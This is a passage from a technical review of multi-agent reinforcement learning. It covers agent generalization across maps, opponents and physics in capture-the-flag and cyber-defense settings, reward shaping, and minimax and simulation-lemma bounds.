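Two years earlier, Jaderberg and colleagues had reported a much more encouraging result for agents that did learn against other learners. Every training match had a new map, so their Quake agents gained little from memorising routes. The researchers then held a tournament on generated maps that were new to both the agents and the human players. Teams of two agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than teams of two people. Humans beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and the estimated chance of that was 5%.

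The agents may have managed this by using their memory. Each network could store information during a match and retrieve it later. On indoor maps, once an agent had found the entrances to both bases, it mainly retrieved memories formed at those entrances. The network's parameters did not need to change for a new map, because the policy included a way to find out where things were.

The tournament also varied the agents' teammates and opponents, which included people, the scripted bots that come with Quake, and simpler versions of the learned agent. In a separate study, two professional games testers, who were free to talk to each other, practised for twelve hours against one fixed pair of agents. By the end, the testers won 25% of games and drew 6.3%, while the agents won about 69%.

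The agents were frozen while their two human opponents could adapt, which is a harder test than a single match against a stranger. The two people did not find a reliable way to win in twelve hours, but that is enough time for at most 144 five-minute games, and a longer or more systematic search might have found one.

Jaderberg and colleagues also ran a test similar to a change of physics. The agents hit their targets with 80% of their tags, compared with 48% for the human players. The researchers artificially lowered the agents' accuracy to about the human level without retraining them. The agents' win rate fell but stayed above that of the humans. The policy had learned to rely on accurate tagging, but it also had other advantages.

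These results don't show which part of the training made the agents more adaptable. It could have been the varied maps or playing in a population of 30. Finding out would require varying the two separately.

### How many maps, and how many opponents?

*Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) used a grid version of capture the flag. In the first experiment, the researchers trained agents on sets of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 generated maps. Each larger set included all the smaller ones, so all the agents had one map in common. Every population had a single member, so the experiment also tests self-play. The researchers repeated the training nine or ten times for each set size, each time continuing until rewards stopped rising.

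The table gives the ratings that the populations earned against one another.

| Training maps | Elo on the shared training map | Elo on new maps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 604 | 258 |
| 10 | 882 | 773 |
| 100 | 1,245 | 1,248 |
| 1,000 | 1,142 | 1,349 |
| 10,000 | 1,124 | 1,369 |

Agents trained on more maps always did better on new maps, but most of the gain came from the first 100 training maps. Going from 1 map to 100 added 990 Elo points, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 added only 20. By the Elo formula, the agent trained on 10,000 maps should score about 99.8% against the agent trained on one, but only about 53% against the agent trained on 1,000.

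On the shared training map, agents trained on 100 maps had the highest rating. Based on the ratings, one of them should score about 67% there against an agent trained on 10,000 maps. Too much variety seems to reduce an agent's skill on any particular map, so the best training set depends on whether the agent will always play on the same one.

The one-map agent in the first row had not mastered even the map it trained on. The ratings imply that it would score just 2 or 3% there against the agent trained on 100 maps, so they do not support overfitting as the explanation for its results. The researchers suggest that training on a single large map makes it hard to learn to find the flag at all, because rewards are so rare. A varied set would include some easier maps, from which the agent could learn the basics.

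The rating of 258 therefore reflects both poor learning and poor transfer. The agent trained on 10,000 maps led the one-map agent by 520 points on the shared map and by 1,111 on new maps. The extra 591 points roughly measure how much worse the one-map agent coped with the change than its rival did. Consistent with this, separate measurements showed that the gap in reward between training maps and new maps shrank as the training set grew, and was close to zero by about 1,000 maps.

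In a second experiment, the researchers trained agents on one map in populations of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 and again matched the populations against one another. The ratings rose from 751 for the single agent, which trained by self-play, to 936, 1,042, 1,123 and finally 1,145 for the population of 16. The largest population should score about 91% against the self-play agent. Nearly half of the gain came from adding a second agent, and doubling the population from 8 to 16 added only 22 points.

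The matches took place on the training map, so this result applies to unfamiliar opponents but not to unfamiliar maps. It is also hard to know how different those opponents were. As a measure of variety, the researchers estimated the probability that two agents from a population would choose different actions in the same situation, and it grew with population size. But they point out that two agents can turn in different directions and still carry out the same plan. All the opponents also came from the same learning algorithm, so a human player or a hand-written script might present a problem that none of the 16 had posed.

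The same study tested the effect of population size in three other games. A bigger population helped in Overcooked, where two cooks must work together, but had no detectable effect in a game about harvesting apples or in one about navigating traffic.

### From the simulator to the sea

The Aquaticus trials of October 2023 tested learned policies on real boats. Beason and colleagues describe 22 games between teams of two, totalling more than three and a half hours of play in coastal water. Six groups from universities and defence laboratories took part. Several trained policies in the Pyquaticus simulator, while the Marine Autonomy Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote rules by hand. A default team, with one easy attacker and one easy defender, served as a baseline.

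| Type of team | Games played | Grabs per game | Captures per game | Tags per game | Score per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default scripts | 9 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Rule-based | 15 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Learned | 20 | Under 1 | Under 1 | 3 | Under 1 |

The learned policies made as many tags as the rule-based teams but hardly ever took a flag. They circled near their own flag or stayed close to the side boundaries. This reduced their opponents' captures, but the opponents still earned points for grabs.

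In the best rule-based strategy, both boats attacked until an intruder entered their half, went back to tag it, and then attacked again. If a tagged defender had to go home, the two attackers faced a single boat. The strategy responds to the boats' current positions and does not depend on what earlier opponents did.

After the move from the simulator to the sea, strong winds and rough water pushed some of the boats with learned policies over the boundary, because they stayed so close to it. The boats also had to run two safety programs at all times. One slowly brought a stray boat back into the field, and the other stopped all motion when boats came dangerously close to each other. Beason and colleagues say that the learned policies were not properly integrated with the collision program. Changing the test site also caused problems with the policies' configuration files, which reduced the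 number of games.

The boundary problem is a plausible case of brittleness. In calm simulated water, a boat that steers accurately can safely follow the edge of the field. In a crosswind, the same course takes it out of bounds. A policy that stayed a few metres inside the line would perform almost as well in the simulator and might have kept the boat in bounds at sea.

Most of the poor results, though, may have come from how the policies learned to play in simulation rather than from conditions at sea. Beason and colleagues report that many of the policies were already extremely defensive during training in simulation, where they rarely grabbed a flag and almost never captured one. Another group of learned agents chose among ready-made behaviours, such as guarding the flag or shielding a teammate, much as Van Stralen's hierarchical agent did. These agents were slightly less defensive, but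 still mostly defended or did nothing.

The published results do not include the same policies' scores against the same opponents in the simulator, so we cannot calculate how much the move to open water lowered their performance. The averages at sea also depend on which teams played each other. When two learned teams met, both often stayed on their own side, and these games lowered the average only for learned teams.

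The rule-based teams also had the advantage of adapting to the target environment. The people who wrote the rules developed the winning strategy through several versions during the first days of the competition, after seeing how earlier versions performed on the water. People who could revise a few rules on site did better than the learned policies of 2023, but the trials do not show how a learned policy would have done with the same opportunity.

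### The competitions of 2024 and 2025

The organisers have since turned the game into an international contest, first held in 2024. *The First International Maritime Capture the Flag Competition* (Dasgupta, Novitzky and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with three boats on each side, whose challenges include coordination, communication, rare rewards and safety. According to the schedule published by MCTF Competition, entries were to qualify against the organisers' own teams at three levels of difficulty, and the best were then to play one another online.

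A contest of this kind thoroughly tests agents against unfamiliar opponents. An agent that had learned to beat the organisers' teams could still fail in the final against a strategy it had never faced. The physics and the playing field stayed the same, so a high placing is little evidence that an agent could handle wind or a different boat. In 2024, entries that used hand-written heuristics or random search did better than those that used deep reinforcement learning. As in the boat trials, these results rank the methods as their developers implemented them, but do not measure how much any one policy's performance fell when its opponents changed.

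*First Call for Participation* (Dasgupta, 2025) announced that the second competition was open to reinforcement learning and other techniques. *Final Call for Participation* (MCTF Competition, 2025) said that teams of three would play first in simulation and then on physical robots. If the same entries meet the same opponents in both settings, the difference between their two scores is the immediate drop that the 2023 trials could not measure. Wind and waves would still vary from game to game, so each pairing would need several games on the water.

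### Defenders of a changing computer network

Research on computer security offers a more controlled comparison. In a simulated attack on an organisation's network, a blue agent defends the machines while a red agent tries to reach an important server. The equivalent of the map is the topology, the pattern of connections between the machines. Ramamurthy and Dhir (2025), in *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense*, tested several learned defenders on a standard network of 13 machines. The defender loses points for every damaging event, so scores are negative, and scores closer to zero are better.

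Ramamurthy and Dhir's baseline was a strong agent from Cardiff University, also trained with PPO. It receives the state of the network as a list of numbers, in which each position always refers to the same machine. They shuffled the order of the machines in the list and left the network, the attackers and the rules unchanged. For an Aquaticus boat, the equivalent would be to swap the inputs that describe the two opposing boats. The baseline's average score over 100 steps fell from −13 to −699 against an attacker called B-Line, and from −16 to −521 against another called Meander.

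This result can be interpreted without a retraining experiment because the game was exactly as hard as before. The difficulty term is therefore zero, and the whole loss comes from the policy. The agent had learned how to respond to particular positions in a list, which was useless once those positions meant something else.

Ramamurthy and Dhir's own agent receives the network as a graph, an unordered set of machines and the connections between them, so shuffling made no difference to it. It scored −42 against B-Line and −20 against Meander both before and after the shuffle. The baseline scored better than this against both attackers before the shuffle. Part of that advantage may come from specialisation, since the researchers trained a separate baseline for each attacker and a single graph agent for both.

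Graph-based defenders can still do worse when the size of a network changes. The study also tested seven older graph-based defenders on networks that had the same general layout but between 10 and 16 machines in a subnet. Each did best at one size, evidently the one it had trained on. The average score was about −27 at those sizes and about −71 at the others. The defender that did best with 10 machines scored −29 with 10 and −57 with 11.

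The new graph agent scored between −15 and −20 at all seven sizes. But Ramamurthy and Dhir had trained it on 256 other topologies and then tuned it on the same seven networks they tested it on. Its good scores show that one policy can handle several known networks, but not how well it would do on an unknown one.

In the test closest to a change during a match, the topology switched halfway through an episode. The baseline was losing 0.47 points per step at step 50, before the switch, and 2.84 by step 100. A second copy of the baseline, trained on the new topology and swapped in at the switch, was losing only 0.59. The new network was therefore only slightly harder to defend than the old one, and training on it avoided nearly all of the first agent's added loss.

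A version of the graph agent was losing 1.20 points per step at the same stage, up from 0.71 at step 50. It did worse than the specialist, although Ramamurthy and Dhir describe its adaptation as seamless. The new topology was also one of the eight it had trained on. Its advantage is that a single policy copes with a switch between familiar networks, so nobody has to notice the switch and bring in another agent.

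Variety could also hurt performance here. With the same two million training steps, the best version of the graph agent scored −34 on 4 topologies, −29 on 64 and −178 on 1,024. In the capture-the-flag experiment, agents trained until their rewards stopped rising, and those trained on 10,000 maps played best on new ones. The security agents were scored on the topologies they had trained on, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but both suggest that agents need enough training to benefit from a larger training set.

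The opponents in these tests were two fixed programs, so this was not self-play either. Ramamurthy and Dhir did train defenders against one attacker and test them against the other. The defender trained only against Meander scored −16 against B-Line, and the one trained only against B-Line scored −21 against Meander. Both scores are good by the study's standards, whereas scores collapsed when the list was shuffled. But with only two attackers, the researchers could not test how the defenders would perform against one with a very different strategy.

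## How much does the design of the reward matter?

The learned boats in the 2023 Aquaticus trials defended well but almost never took a flag, and the reward they trained on is one possible cause. An experimenter can test the effect of a reward in several ways. Rescoring applies a different reward to the same matches without changing the policy. Retraining starts a new policy from scratch under the new reward. Adapting continues training the old policy under the new reward.

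Suppose that the reward consists of a fixed amount $w_k$ for each event of type $k$, such as a tag or a capture. The expected return of a policy $\pi$ is then

$$J_w(\pi)=\sum_k w_k\,n_k(\pi)$$

where $n_k(\pi)$ is the expected number of events of type $k$ in a match, with later events discounted. For a frozen policy, the numbers $n_k$ are constants. If a boat averages two tags per match (after discounting), raising the tag reward by 10 raises its return by exactly 20. Retraining can produce a different policy, so all the $n_k$ can change, and they can change abruptly.

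### Tags or captures?

Beason and colleagues list the default rewards in Pyquaticus for both teams. The last column shows what each event is worth on the scoreboard.

| Event | Team responsible | Other team | Sum | Match points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tags a boat without a flag | 100 | −100 | 0 | 0 |
| Tags a flag carrier | 50 | −100 | −50 | 0 |
| Grabs the flag | 50 | −50 | 0 | 1 |
| Captures the flag | 100 | −100 | 0 | 2 |
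| Leaves the field | −100 | 0 | −100 | 0 |

The training game is not zero-sum because two of the sums are not zero. It matters more for the boats' tactics that an ordinary tag earns as much reward as a capture, even though a tag scores no points.

Under the default rewards, two tags bring 200, while grabbing and capturing one flag brings 150. If both took the same time, an assumption made here for illustration, an agent that maximises its reward would tag, and its team would score no points when it could have scored three. Lowering the tag reward from 100 to 70 would reverse the preference, because two tags would then bring only 140.

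The best policy switches from tagging to attacking when the tag reward falls below 75. A cut from 100 to 80 would therefore not change the best policy, but a cut from 76 to 74 would. The smaller cut would lower the best available return only from 152 to 150, so someone watching the training reward would hardly notice the change, even though it would take the boat from zero match points to three.

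Discounting moves the switching point. Suppose the agent can either make tags at steps 100 and 200 or grab the flag at step 100 and capture it at step 200, with $\gamma=0.99$. The two tags are worth about 50 and the grab and capture about 32, because most of the reward for the flag arrives late. With a tag reward of 70, the tags are still worth 35, so the agent goes on tagging. The tag reward would have to fall below about 63 for the agent to switch to the flag.

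The default rewards also penalize failed attacks heavily. A blue attacker loses 100 if red tags it before it reaches the flag, while a successful attack earns 150. Ignoring discounting, attacking is better than staying at home and earning nothing only if it succeeds more than 40% of the time. If every failure comes after the grab, the attacker keeps the 50 it earned for grabbing the flag, and the threshold falls to 25%. A beginner will succeed far less often than that. On the scoreboard, a failed attack doesn't directly lose any points, and a boat that is tagged after grabbing the flag still earns one.

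Beason and colleagues explain the defensive play differently. Their agents rarely reached a flag during training, so they seldom received the rewards that would have encouraged them to attack, and each of those rewards came only after a long series of actions. Both explanations may be right. But the 2023 entrants trained with their own modified versions of the default rewards, so we cannot tell from the table why their boats played as they did.

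A policy that prefers tagging also depends on its opponents. A boat can tag only an intruder, so against a red team that stays at home, the policy earns nothing and the match ends 0–0. In self-play, both sides may learn to wait, so that neither has an intruder to tag.

### Experiments with changed rewards

The Atari game *Kangaroo* is a real example. The player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb to her joey, but monkeys get in the way. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, found that punching monkeys brought 4.5 times as many points as reaching the joey, and agents trained on the ordinary score learned to punch. When the researchers changed the environment by removing the monkeys and falling coconuts and starting the agent on a random floor, agents did learn to reach the joey.

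HackAtari is a collection of 50 variations on 16 Atari games that lets experimenters replace the reward. In *Seaquest*, a submarine game, the original score rewards shooting enemies but not rescuing divers. Delfosse and colleagues asked a large language model to write a reward for rescues, and agents trained with PPO learned to earn it. The experiment shows that a new reward can redirect training, but the agents faced programmed enemies, so it doesn't show what happens when an opponent is also learning.

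A 2019 experiment measured what a team gained and lost when its designers removed a single penalty. Garg, Hasan and colleagues (2019), in *Defensive Escort Teams via Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots to escort a payload through moving obstacles. The team earned 1 when the payload reached its goal and lost 1 for a collision. It also paid a penalty at every step for each obstacle inside a protected zone, or cordon, around the payload:

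$$-0.05\left(1-\frac{d}{5}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the obstacle's distance from the payload in metres, and the cordon has a radius of 5 metres. The penalty has a factor of only 0.05, but it accumulates with each step. An obstacle 2.5 metres away adds a penalty of 0.025 per step, so after 40 steps, ignoring discounting, the total cancels the reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Those 40 steps take about eight seconds, while the whole journey takes at least 80 seconds.

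Garg and colleagues removed the cordon penalty and retrained the escorts. The new team was up to 26% more successful at getting the payload to its goal, but at best 12% as good at protecting the cordon. The improvement came from retraining, which let the escorts stop guarding a zone that no longer affected their reward. Rescoring the original team without the penalty would have raised its return without changing its collisions. The task was cooperative, with no learning opponents to exploit the unguarded cordon.

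### Shaping that preserves the goal

The grab reward in Aquaticus is an example of reward shaping, the practice of adding intermediate rewards to make a task easier to learn. It helps an untrained agent, which would otherwise learn nothing until it completed a capture by chance. However, the agent may pursue the intermediate reward instead of the capture. A boat that earned 10 for every approach to the flag, and lost nothing for retreating, could earn more by moving back and forth than by capturing the flag.

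Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a way around this in 1999. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which might be higher when a boat is closer to the enemy flag. The additional reward for moving from $s$ to the next state $s'$ is

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The agent gains when it moves to a state of higher potential and has to pay when it moves back. Over a match of $T$ steps, the discounted additions form a sum in which the intermediate terms cancel:

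$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the final state has a potential of zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. This term depends only on where the match started, so shaping shifts the return of every policy by the same amount and leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

The result requires several conditions:

- The potential must depend on the state. A bonus for a particular action, such as turning towards the flag, doesn't qualify in this version of the theorem, although later work allows a potential that changes over time.
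- The potential must be zero when the match ends. Otherwise, the agent gains something by finishing in a favourable position, even if it has captured nothing.
- The shaping reward and the learning algorithm must use the same $\gamma$.

*SAT-MARL* (2020), a study of training several agents to meet given specifications, broke the last condition by using a discount factor of 1.0 for shaping and 0.95 for learning in most of its experiments. Under this mismatch, a boat that moved from a potential of 0 to a potential of 10 and back would gain 10 and then lose 10, but discounting would reduce the loss to 9.5, so each round trip would earn 0.5. With 0.95 in both places, the boat would gain 9.5 and lose 9.5, earning nothing. The researchers found that the mismatch made little difference in one of their scenarios, but this doesn't show that it is harmless in others.

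The default Aquaticus rewards are not potential-based. A potential-based version of the grab reward could assign a potential of 50 to holding the enemy flag. The boat would then gain about 50 for a grab and lose 50 when it stopped holding the flag, whether because of a tag or a capture. The tagging reward would have to be removed or given a similar form, because a boat currently gets 100 for each tag and never loses it.

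### Which equilibrium will training reach?

With several learners, the best policy for one depends on the others' policies, so the theorem is stated in terms of Nash equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only its own. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) proves that potential-based shaping preserves all the Nash equilibria and adds no new ones. Each player $i$ can have its own potential $\Phi_i$. If the other players' policies stay fixed, shaping shifts the returns of all player $i$'s policies by the same amount, so a change of policy that did not improve its return before shaping does not improve it afterward. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko published a proof of the same guarantee in 2011.

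Lu and colleagues also proved a converse, that any shaping reward without the potential-based form changes the equilibria of at least one game. It may leave the equilibria of other games unchanged.

A bonus that rewards one agent for another's success replaces the original game with a different one. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) uses the prisoner's dilemma as its example. Two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If each player instead receives the sum of both payoffs, each gets 6 when both cooperate, 5 when only one defects and 2 when both defect, so cooperating is always better.

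Even proper shaping can affect which equilibrium the agents reach. Suppose that two blue boats each choose to attack or guard. If both attack, each earns 3. If both guard, each earns 1. If only one attacks, it earns 0 and its partner earns 1. Attacking together and guarding together are both equilibria, because a boat that switched alone would drop from 3 to 1 in the first case and from 1 to 0 in the second. Shaping with a potential that is higher near the enemy flag preserves both equilibria, but it may lead both boats to try attacking early in training, and they may then discover the better equilibrium.

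A 2003 result by Eric Wiewiora explains how this can happen. As *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) recounts, he showed that potential-based shaping is equivalent to changing the learner's initial estimates. Learners that start from different estimates gather different experience and can settle on different behavior. *SAT-MARL* notes that shaping can therefore improve or worsen performance.

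In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria have the same value, so reaching a different one does not change the result that perfect play guarantees. It can still change how the policy plays against weaker opponents or on a new map. Neural networks with limited training time may also fail to reach any equilibrium, and the theorem guarantees nothing about the policies they learn instead.

### Do agents need anything besides the result?

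In 2018, Jaderberg and colleagues trained one Quake agent on the match result alone, with a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end, and it learned nothing. A match lasted 4,500 steps and the discount factor was 0.99, so a win 30 seconds away counted for only about 1% of its value, and at the start of a match it counted for practically nothing.

Agents that trained on Quake's own points learned, but stopped improving before they reached the level of strong human players. Those points favour flags much more than the Aquaticus rewards do. A capture is worth 6 points, picking up the enemy flag 1, tagging a flag carrier 2 and tagging any other opponent 1. A pickup and capture together earn 7 points, so tagging is the better choice only if a player can make more than seven ordinary tags in the same time.

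Jaderberg and colleagues' main agents instead used internal rewards that evolved during training. The weight on each event started at a random value, positive if the event helps the team and negative if it hurts it. Early in training, the agents put a large weight on picking up the enemy flag. Later this weight fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an enemy capture doubled. The agents also defended their base more towards the end. A reward that helps a beginner find the flag may be less useful to an expert, so a fixed set of weights would be a compromise between the two.

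The researchers also tested frozen agents on new maps in "fetch", which is capture the flag without opponents. This test helps to separate the effect of the evolved rewards from that of the agents' other features. Agents with population training and Quake's fixed points as rewards scored an average of 14 flags per match. Agents with the same network and population training but evolved rewards scored 23. Agents with that network that had trained only on fetch, with rewards just for picking up and capturing flags, scored 30. The reward used in training thus made a large difference to how well frozen agents played a changed game, though agents that had practised that game still did better. The averages come from ten thousand matches, but repeating the training could have produced somewhat different agents.

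More recent work suggests that a strong agent can sometimes learn from the result alone. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that received 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and no intermediate rewards, although its self-play games averaged about 730 turns. In 2026 the agent finished first in all ten weekly rankings of a two-month trial against human players and other programs. Earlier work on a bot for the same game had reported that self-play without shaping led to an overly aggressive strategy that opponents could exploit. In that work, the agent trained with potential-based shaping won 71.9% of its games against the agent trained without it.

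The 2026 study compared the two kinds of reward directly, with four training runs for each. After 24 hours, the shaped agents led by an average of 150 Elo points, or an expected score of about 70%. After 48 hours, the lead was 90 points, or about 63%. The final agent trained on roughly ten times as much data. The researchers suspect that the advantage of shaping would shrink further at that scale, but they did not test this.

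The researchers also helped the agent by first placing the two bases only two to six cells apart and increasing the distance as it improved, because a beginner almost never captures the opponent's base on a full-size map. In capture the flag, the equivalent would be to start with the flags close together. This gives the agent early wins without rewarding it for anything except winning.

*Territory Paint Wars* (2026) reports the opposite experiment, in which an agent trained without any reward for winning. It received only 0.1 for each tile gained and a bonus of 0.5 for locking territory, yet it won 87.1% of its evaluation games, compared with about 77% for the agent that also received a reward for the result. Removing the variety of training opponents, by contrast, reduced the win rate to 21.6%. Gaining territory is presumably close to what it takes to win this game, so the step rewards were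 a good guide to winning, whereas tagging in Aquaticus is a much poorer one.

### Adapting an existing policy

None of these experiments shows how quickly a trained competitor adjusts to a new reward. The closest is the Quake experiment, in which weaker agents copied the networks and internal rewards of stronger ones. The system sometimes altered the copied rewards, and the agent then trained for at least 1,000 games before the next alteration. But the alterations were meant to find better rewards, and the agents were still improving for other reasons, so their win rates do not show how long they took to adjust.

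Adapting a trained agent may be harder than training a new one if the old policy avoids the events that the new reward favours. Suppose that a defensive boat grabs the flag once in 1,000 matches. Doubling the grab reward from 50 to 100 adds an average of only 0.05 per match to its return, and the reward is unchanged in the other 999 matches. A new agent that still tries actions at random might grab the flag more often. The same reward can therefore turn a new agent into an attacker but leave a trained defender unchanged.

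Chance differences between training runs make rewards harder to compare. In the Generals.io experiment, the best agent without shaping was rated above two of the four shaped agents after 48 hours, even though shaping was better on average. Training only one agent of each kind could therefore have led to the wrong conclusion. *IRumAI* (2026) tested the effect of removing potential-based shaping in the card game Indian Rummy, but limited computing power allowed only one run per condition, so its result is weak evidence about shaping in general.

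How much the reward design matters thus depends mainly on the training process, which includes the algorithm, the discount factor, the opponents and the starting policy. Changing the reward after training changes the return calculated from a policy's event counts, but not how the policy plays, unless it observes its own reward during play, as the Quake agents did. Match records from the 2023 Aquaticus boats could be used to calculate how their returns would change if a tag were worth 70. To find out whether that reward would have made the boats attack, the teams would have to train several new policies with each reward, against the same opponents, and compare the points they scored.

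## Why can an agent that wins in self-play fail when the game changes?

Ideally, self-play ends with a policy that no opponent can beat on average. This mathematical guarantee holds only for the game in which the agent trained. In practice, training often falls short of this ideal, so an agent that does well in self-play may have weaknesses even under the original rules.

### What a minimax policy guarantees

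Consider a two-player zero-sum game in which blue uses the policy $\pi$ and red uses $\sigma$, and let $J(\pi,\sigma)$ be blue's expected return. The value of the game is

$$v^*=\max_{\pi}\min_{\sigma}J(\pi,\sigma)=\min_{\sigma}\max_{\pi}J(\pi,\sigma)$$

In the first expression, blue commits to a policy and red then chooses the reply that hurts blue most. In the second, red has to commit first. Because the two are equal, blue loses nothing by announcing its policy in advance. A policy $\pi^*$ that achieves the maximum in the first expression is a minimax policy, and it satisfies

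$$J(\pi^*,\sigma)\ \ge\ v^*\quad\text{for every }\sigma$$

This is a strong guarantee because it holds however well or badly red plays, even if red is unlike any opponent blue met in training. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that minimax policies exist for discounted zero-sum games that last many steps. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* explains that they can be computed by starting with a guess for the value of each state. Each state then becomes a one-step game whose payoffs are the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Solving these games gives better guesses, and each repetition multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$.

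The inequality covers every opponent who plays by the same rules, but not a red team with faster boats. Boat speed is part of the environment dynamics, and $J$ is calculated from one particular set of dynamics and rewards.

A two-state example from the same work shows how much the dynamics can affect the return an agent can guarantee. The players alternate between state A, where the one-step game is worth 0 to blue, and state B, where it is worth 1. With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.9$, blue can guarantee an expected discounted return of about 5.26 from state B by choosing between its two actions with equal probability in both states. If the dynamics change so that the players never leave A once they reach it, blue's old policy is still the best available, but it guarantees only 1 from state B. More training beforehand could not have prevented this drop, because the game itself has become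 harder for blue.

### One changed payoff in rock-paper-scissors

A change can also make a policy fail even though the value of the game stays the same. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the uniform policy, which plays each action a third of the time, is minimax.

Let rock now beat scissors by 2 instead of 1. The table gives the payoffs to the player who chooses the row.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
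|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −2 | 1 | 0 |

If the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $q$, the expected payoffs are

$$\text{rock: } 2q-p\qquad \text{paper: } r-q\qquad \text{scissors: } p-2r$$

Against the old uniform policy, rock earns $2/3-1/3=1/3$ per round, paper earns 0 and scissors loses 1/3. An opponent who always plays rock therefore wins 100 points on average over 300 rounds from a player no one could exploit before the change.

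A policy is safe again only if none of the three actions earns more than zero against it. That requires $2q\le p$, $r\le q$ and $p\le 2r$, which can all hold only if $r=q$ and $p=2r$. The new equilibrium is (1/4, 1/2, 1/4). The extra payoff for rock makes paper more common, because paper beats opponents who play rock to get that payoff.

Neither self-play nor the win rate would reveal the problem. Two copies of the uniform policy still break even against each other. But the uniform policy loses points to an opponent that has adjusted to the new payoffs by always playing rock. It still wins a third of the rounds and loses a third, but each loss now takes away twice as many points as a win adds.

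*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* notes that the value of a one-round game cannot move by more than the largest change in any payoff. The same limit applies to the amount that a frozen policy guarantees. Here the largest change is 1, the value stays at 0, and the uniform policy's guarantee falls by 1/3.

### Small errors over many steps

A match of capture the flag has hundreds of steps, so a small change in the dynamics has many chances to matter. To bound its effect, we hold both policies fixed and treat the opponent as part of the dynamics. We assume rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and let $e$ be the largest L1 error in the transition probabilities at any state. The L1 error at a state is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of all next states. An error of 0.01 means that 0.5% of the probability has moved, because the sum counts it both where it left and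 where it arrived.

The standard result, called the simulation lemma, limits the change in the policy's value $V$:

$$|V-V'|\ \le\ \frac{\gamma\,e\,R_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The intuition behind the formula is that two states can differ in value by at most $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so moving a share $e/2$ of the probability from one to the other lowers the expected value by at most $\gamma eR_{\max}/(2(1-\gamma))$. The same error can occur at every later step, and adding up the discounted losses divides this bound by another $1-\gamma$.

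With $\gamma=0.99$, $e=0.01$ and $R_{\max}=1$, the limit is 49.5. The highest possible value is 100, for an agent that earns 1 at every step forever. By this formula, moving half a percent of the probability could therefore reduce the agent's value by almost half of the maximum. With $\gamma=0.9$, the same error could reduce it by at most 0.45 out of 10, so the possible loss depends heavily on how far ahead the rewards lie.

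The figure of 49.5 is a ceiling and should not be read as a forecast. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that the standard formula counts some of the error more than once. It lets the dynamics misplace another 0.5% of the probability at every step without allowing for what has already gone astray. For $e=0.03$, it gives a limit of 148.5, which is more than the agent could possibly have earned. Their own bound, for unchanged rewards, is

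$$|V-V'|\ \le\ \frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}-\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma(1-e/2)}$$

This gives 33.1 in the example and about 60 for $e=0.03$. No smaller bound can hold in general, because Lobel and Parr constructed a case that reaches this one. The agent starts in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. It never leaves that state in the source environment, but in the target environment it has a 0.5% chance at each step of falling into a state with no reward and no exit. For a boat, this would be like a small risk of permanent engine failure.

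Most changes do less harm. If the engine has a 10% chance of restarting at each step, the transition error is still 0.01, but the value falls by about 4.3 instead of 33.1. If the misplaced probability leads to states that are just as good, the value does not fall at all. The size of a change in physics is therefore a poor predictor of how much the value will fall, unless we also know whether the agent can recover.

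Lobel and Parr's argument also implies that if an agent learns the best policy for one environment and then plays in the other, it falls short of the best policy there by at most twice the bound, or 66.2 in the example. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that because these bounds are tight, sharper analysis of the gap can add little, and better simulators will have to come from changing what the simulator learns to predict.

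All of this assumes that the opponent stays the same. When the red defender described earlier chased more often, the risk of a tag rose from 30% to 70%, which is an L1 error of 0.8. An ordinary change of tactics can produce a far larger L1 error than a change in the weather. With an error of 0.8, even the tight bound allows a loss of more than 97 out of 100.

### Learning the habits of one partner

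Self-play often fails to produce the minimax policy assumed so far. *DiffFP* (2025), which proposes a self-play method for continuous control, explains that self-play can in principle reach an equilibrium if each round of learning finds a best response. In practice, learning may cycle or settle on a policy that no small adjustment improves, or the network may be unable to represent the right policy. Rock-paper-scissors illustrates the last problem, since an agent that always picks the action it rates highest cannot mix three actions at random. The usual proofs for a single learner also don't apply, because the opponent keeps changing.

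A common result of competitive training is co-adaptation, in which two learners become increasingly specialised in playing each other. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports that pursuing drones learned to avoid the edge of the arena because they were penalised for leaving it. The drone they were chasing quickly learned to fly close to the walls, and the researchers had to add a penalty to stop it. The tactic worked because these pursuers avoided the walls, and it would be much less effective against pursuers that did not.

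*Territory Paint Wars* measured how far co-adaptation can go. Two agents, pink and green, move around a 10-by-10 grid of tiles. Each paints the tiles it visits and can lock a tile so the other cannot take it. Whoever holds more tiles after 250 steps wins. The agents had separate networks and trained against each other at the same time.

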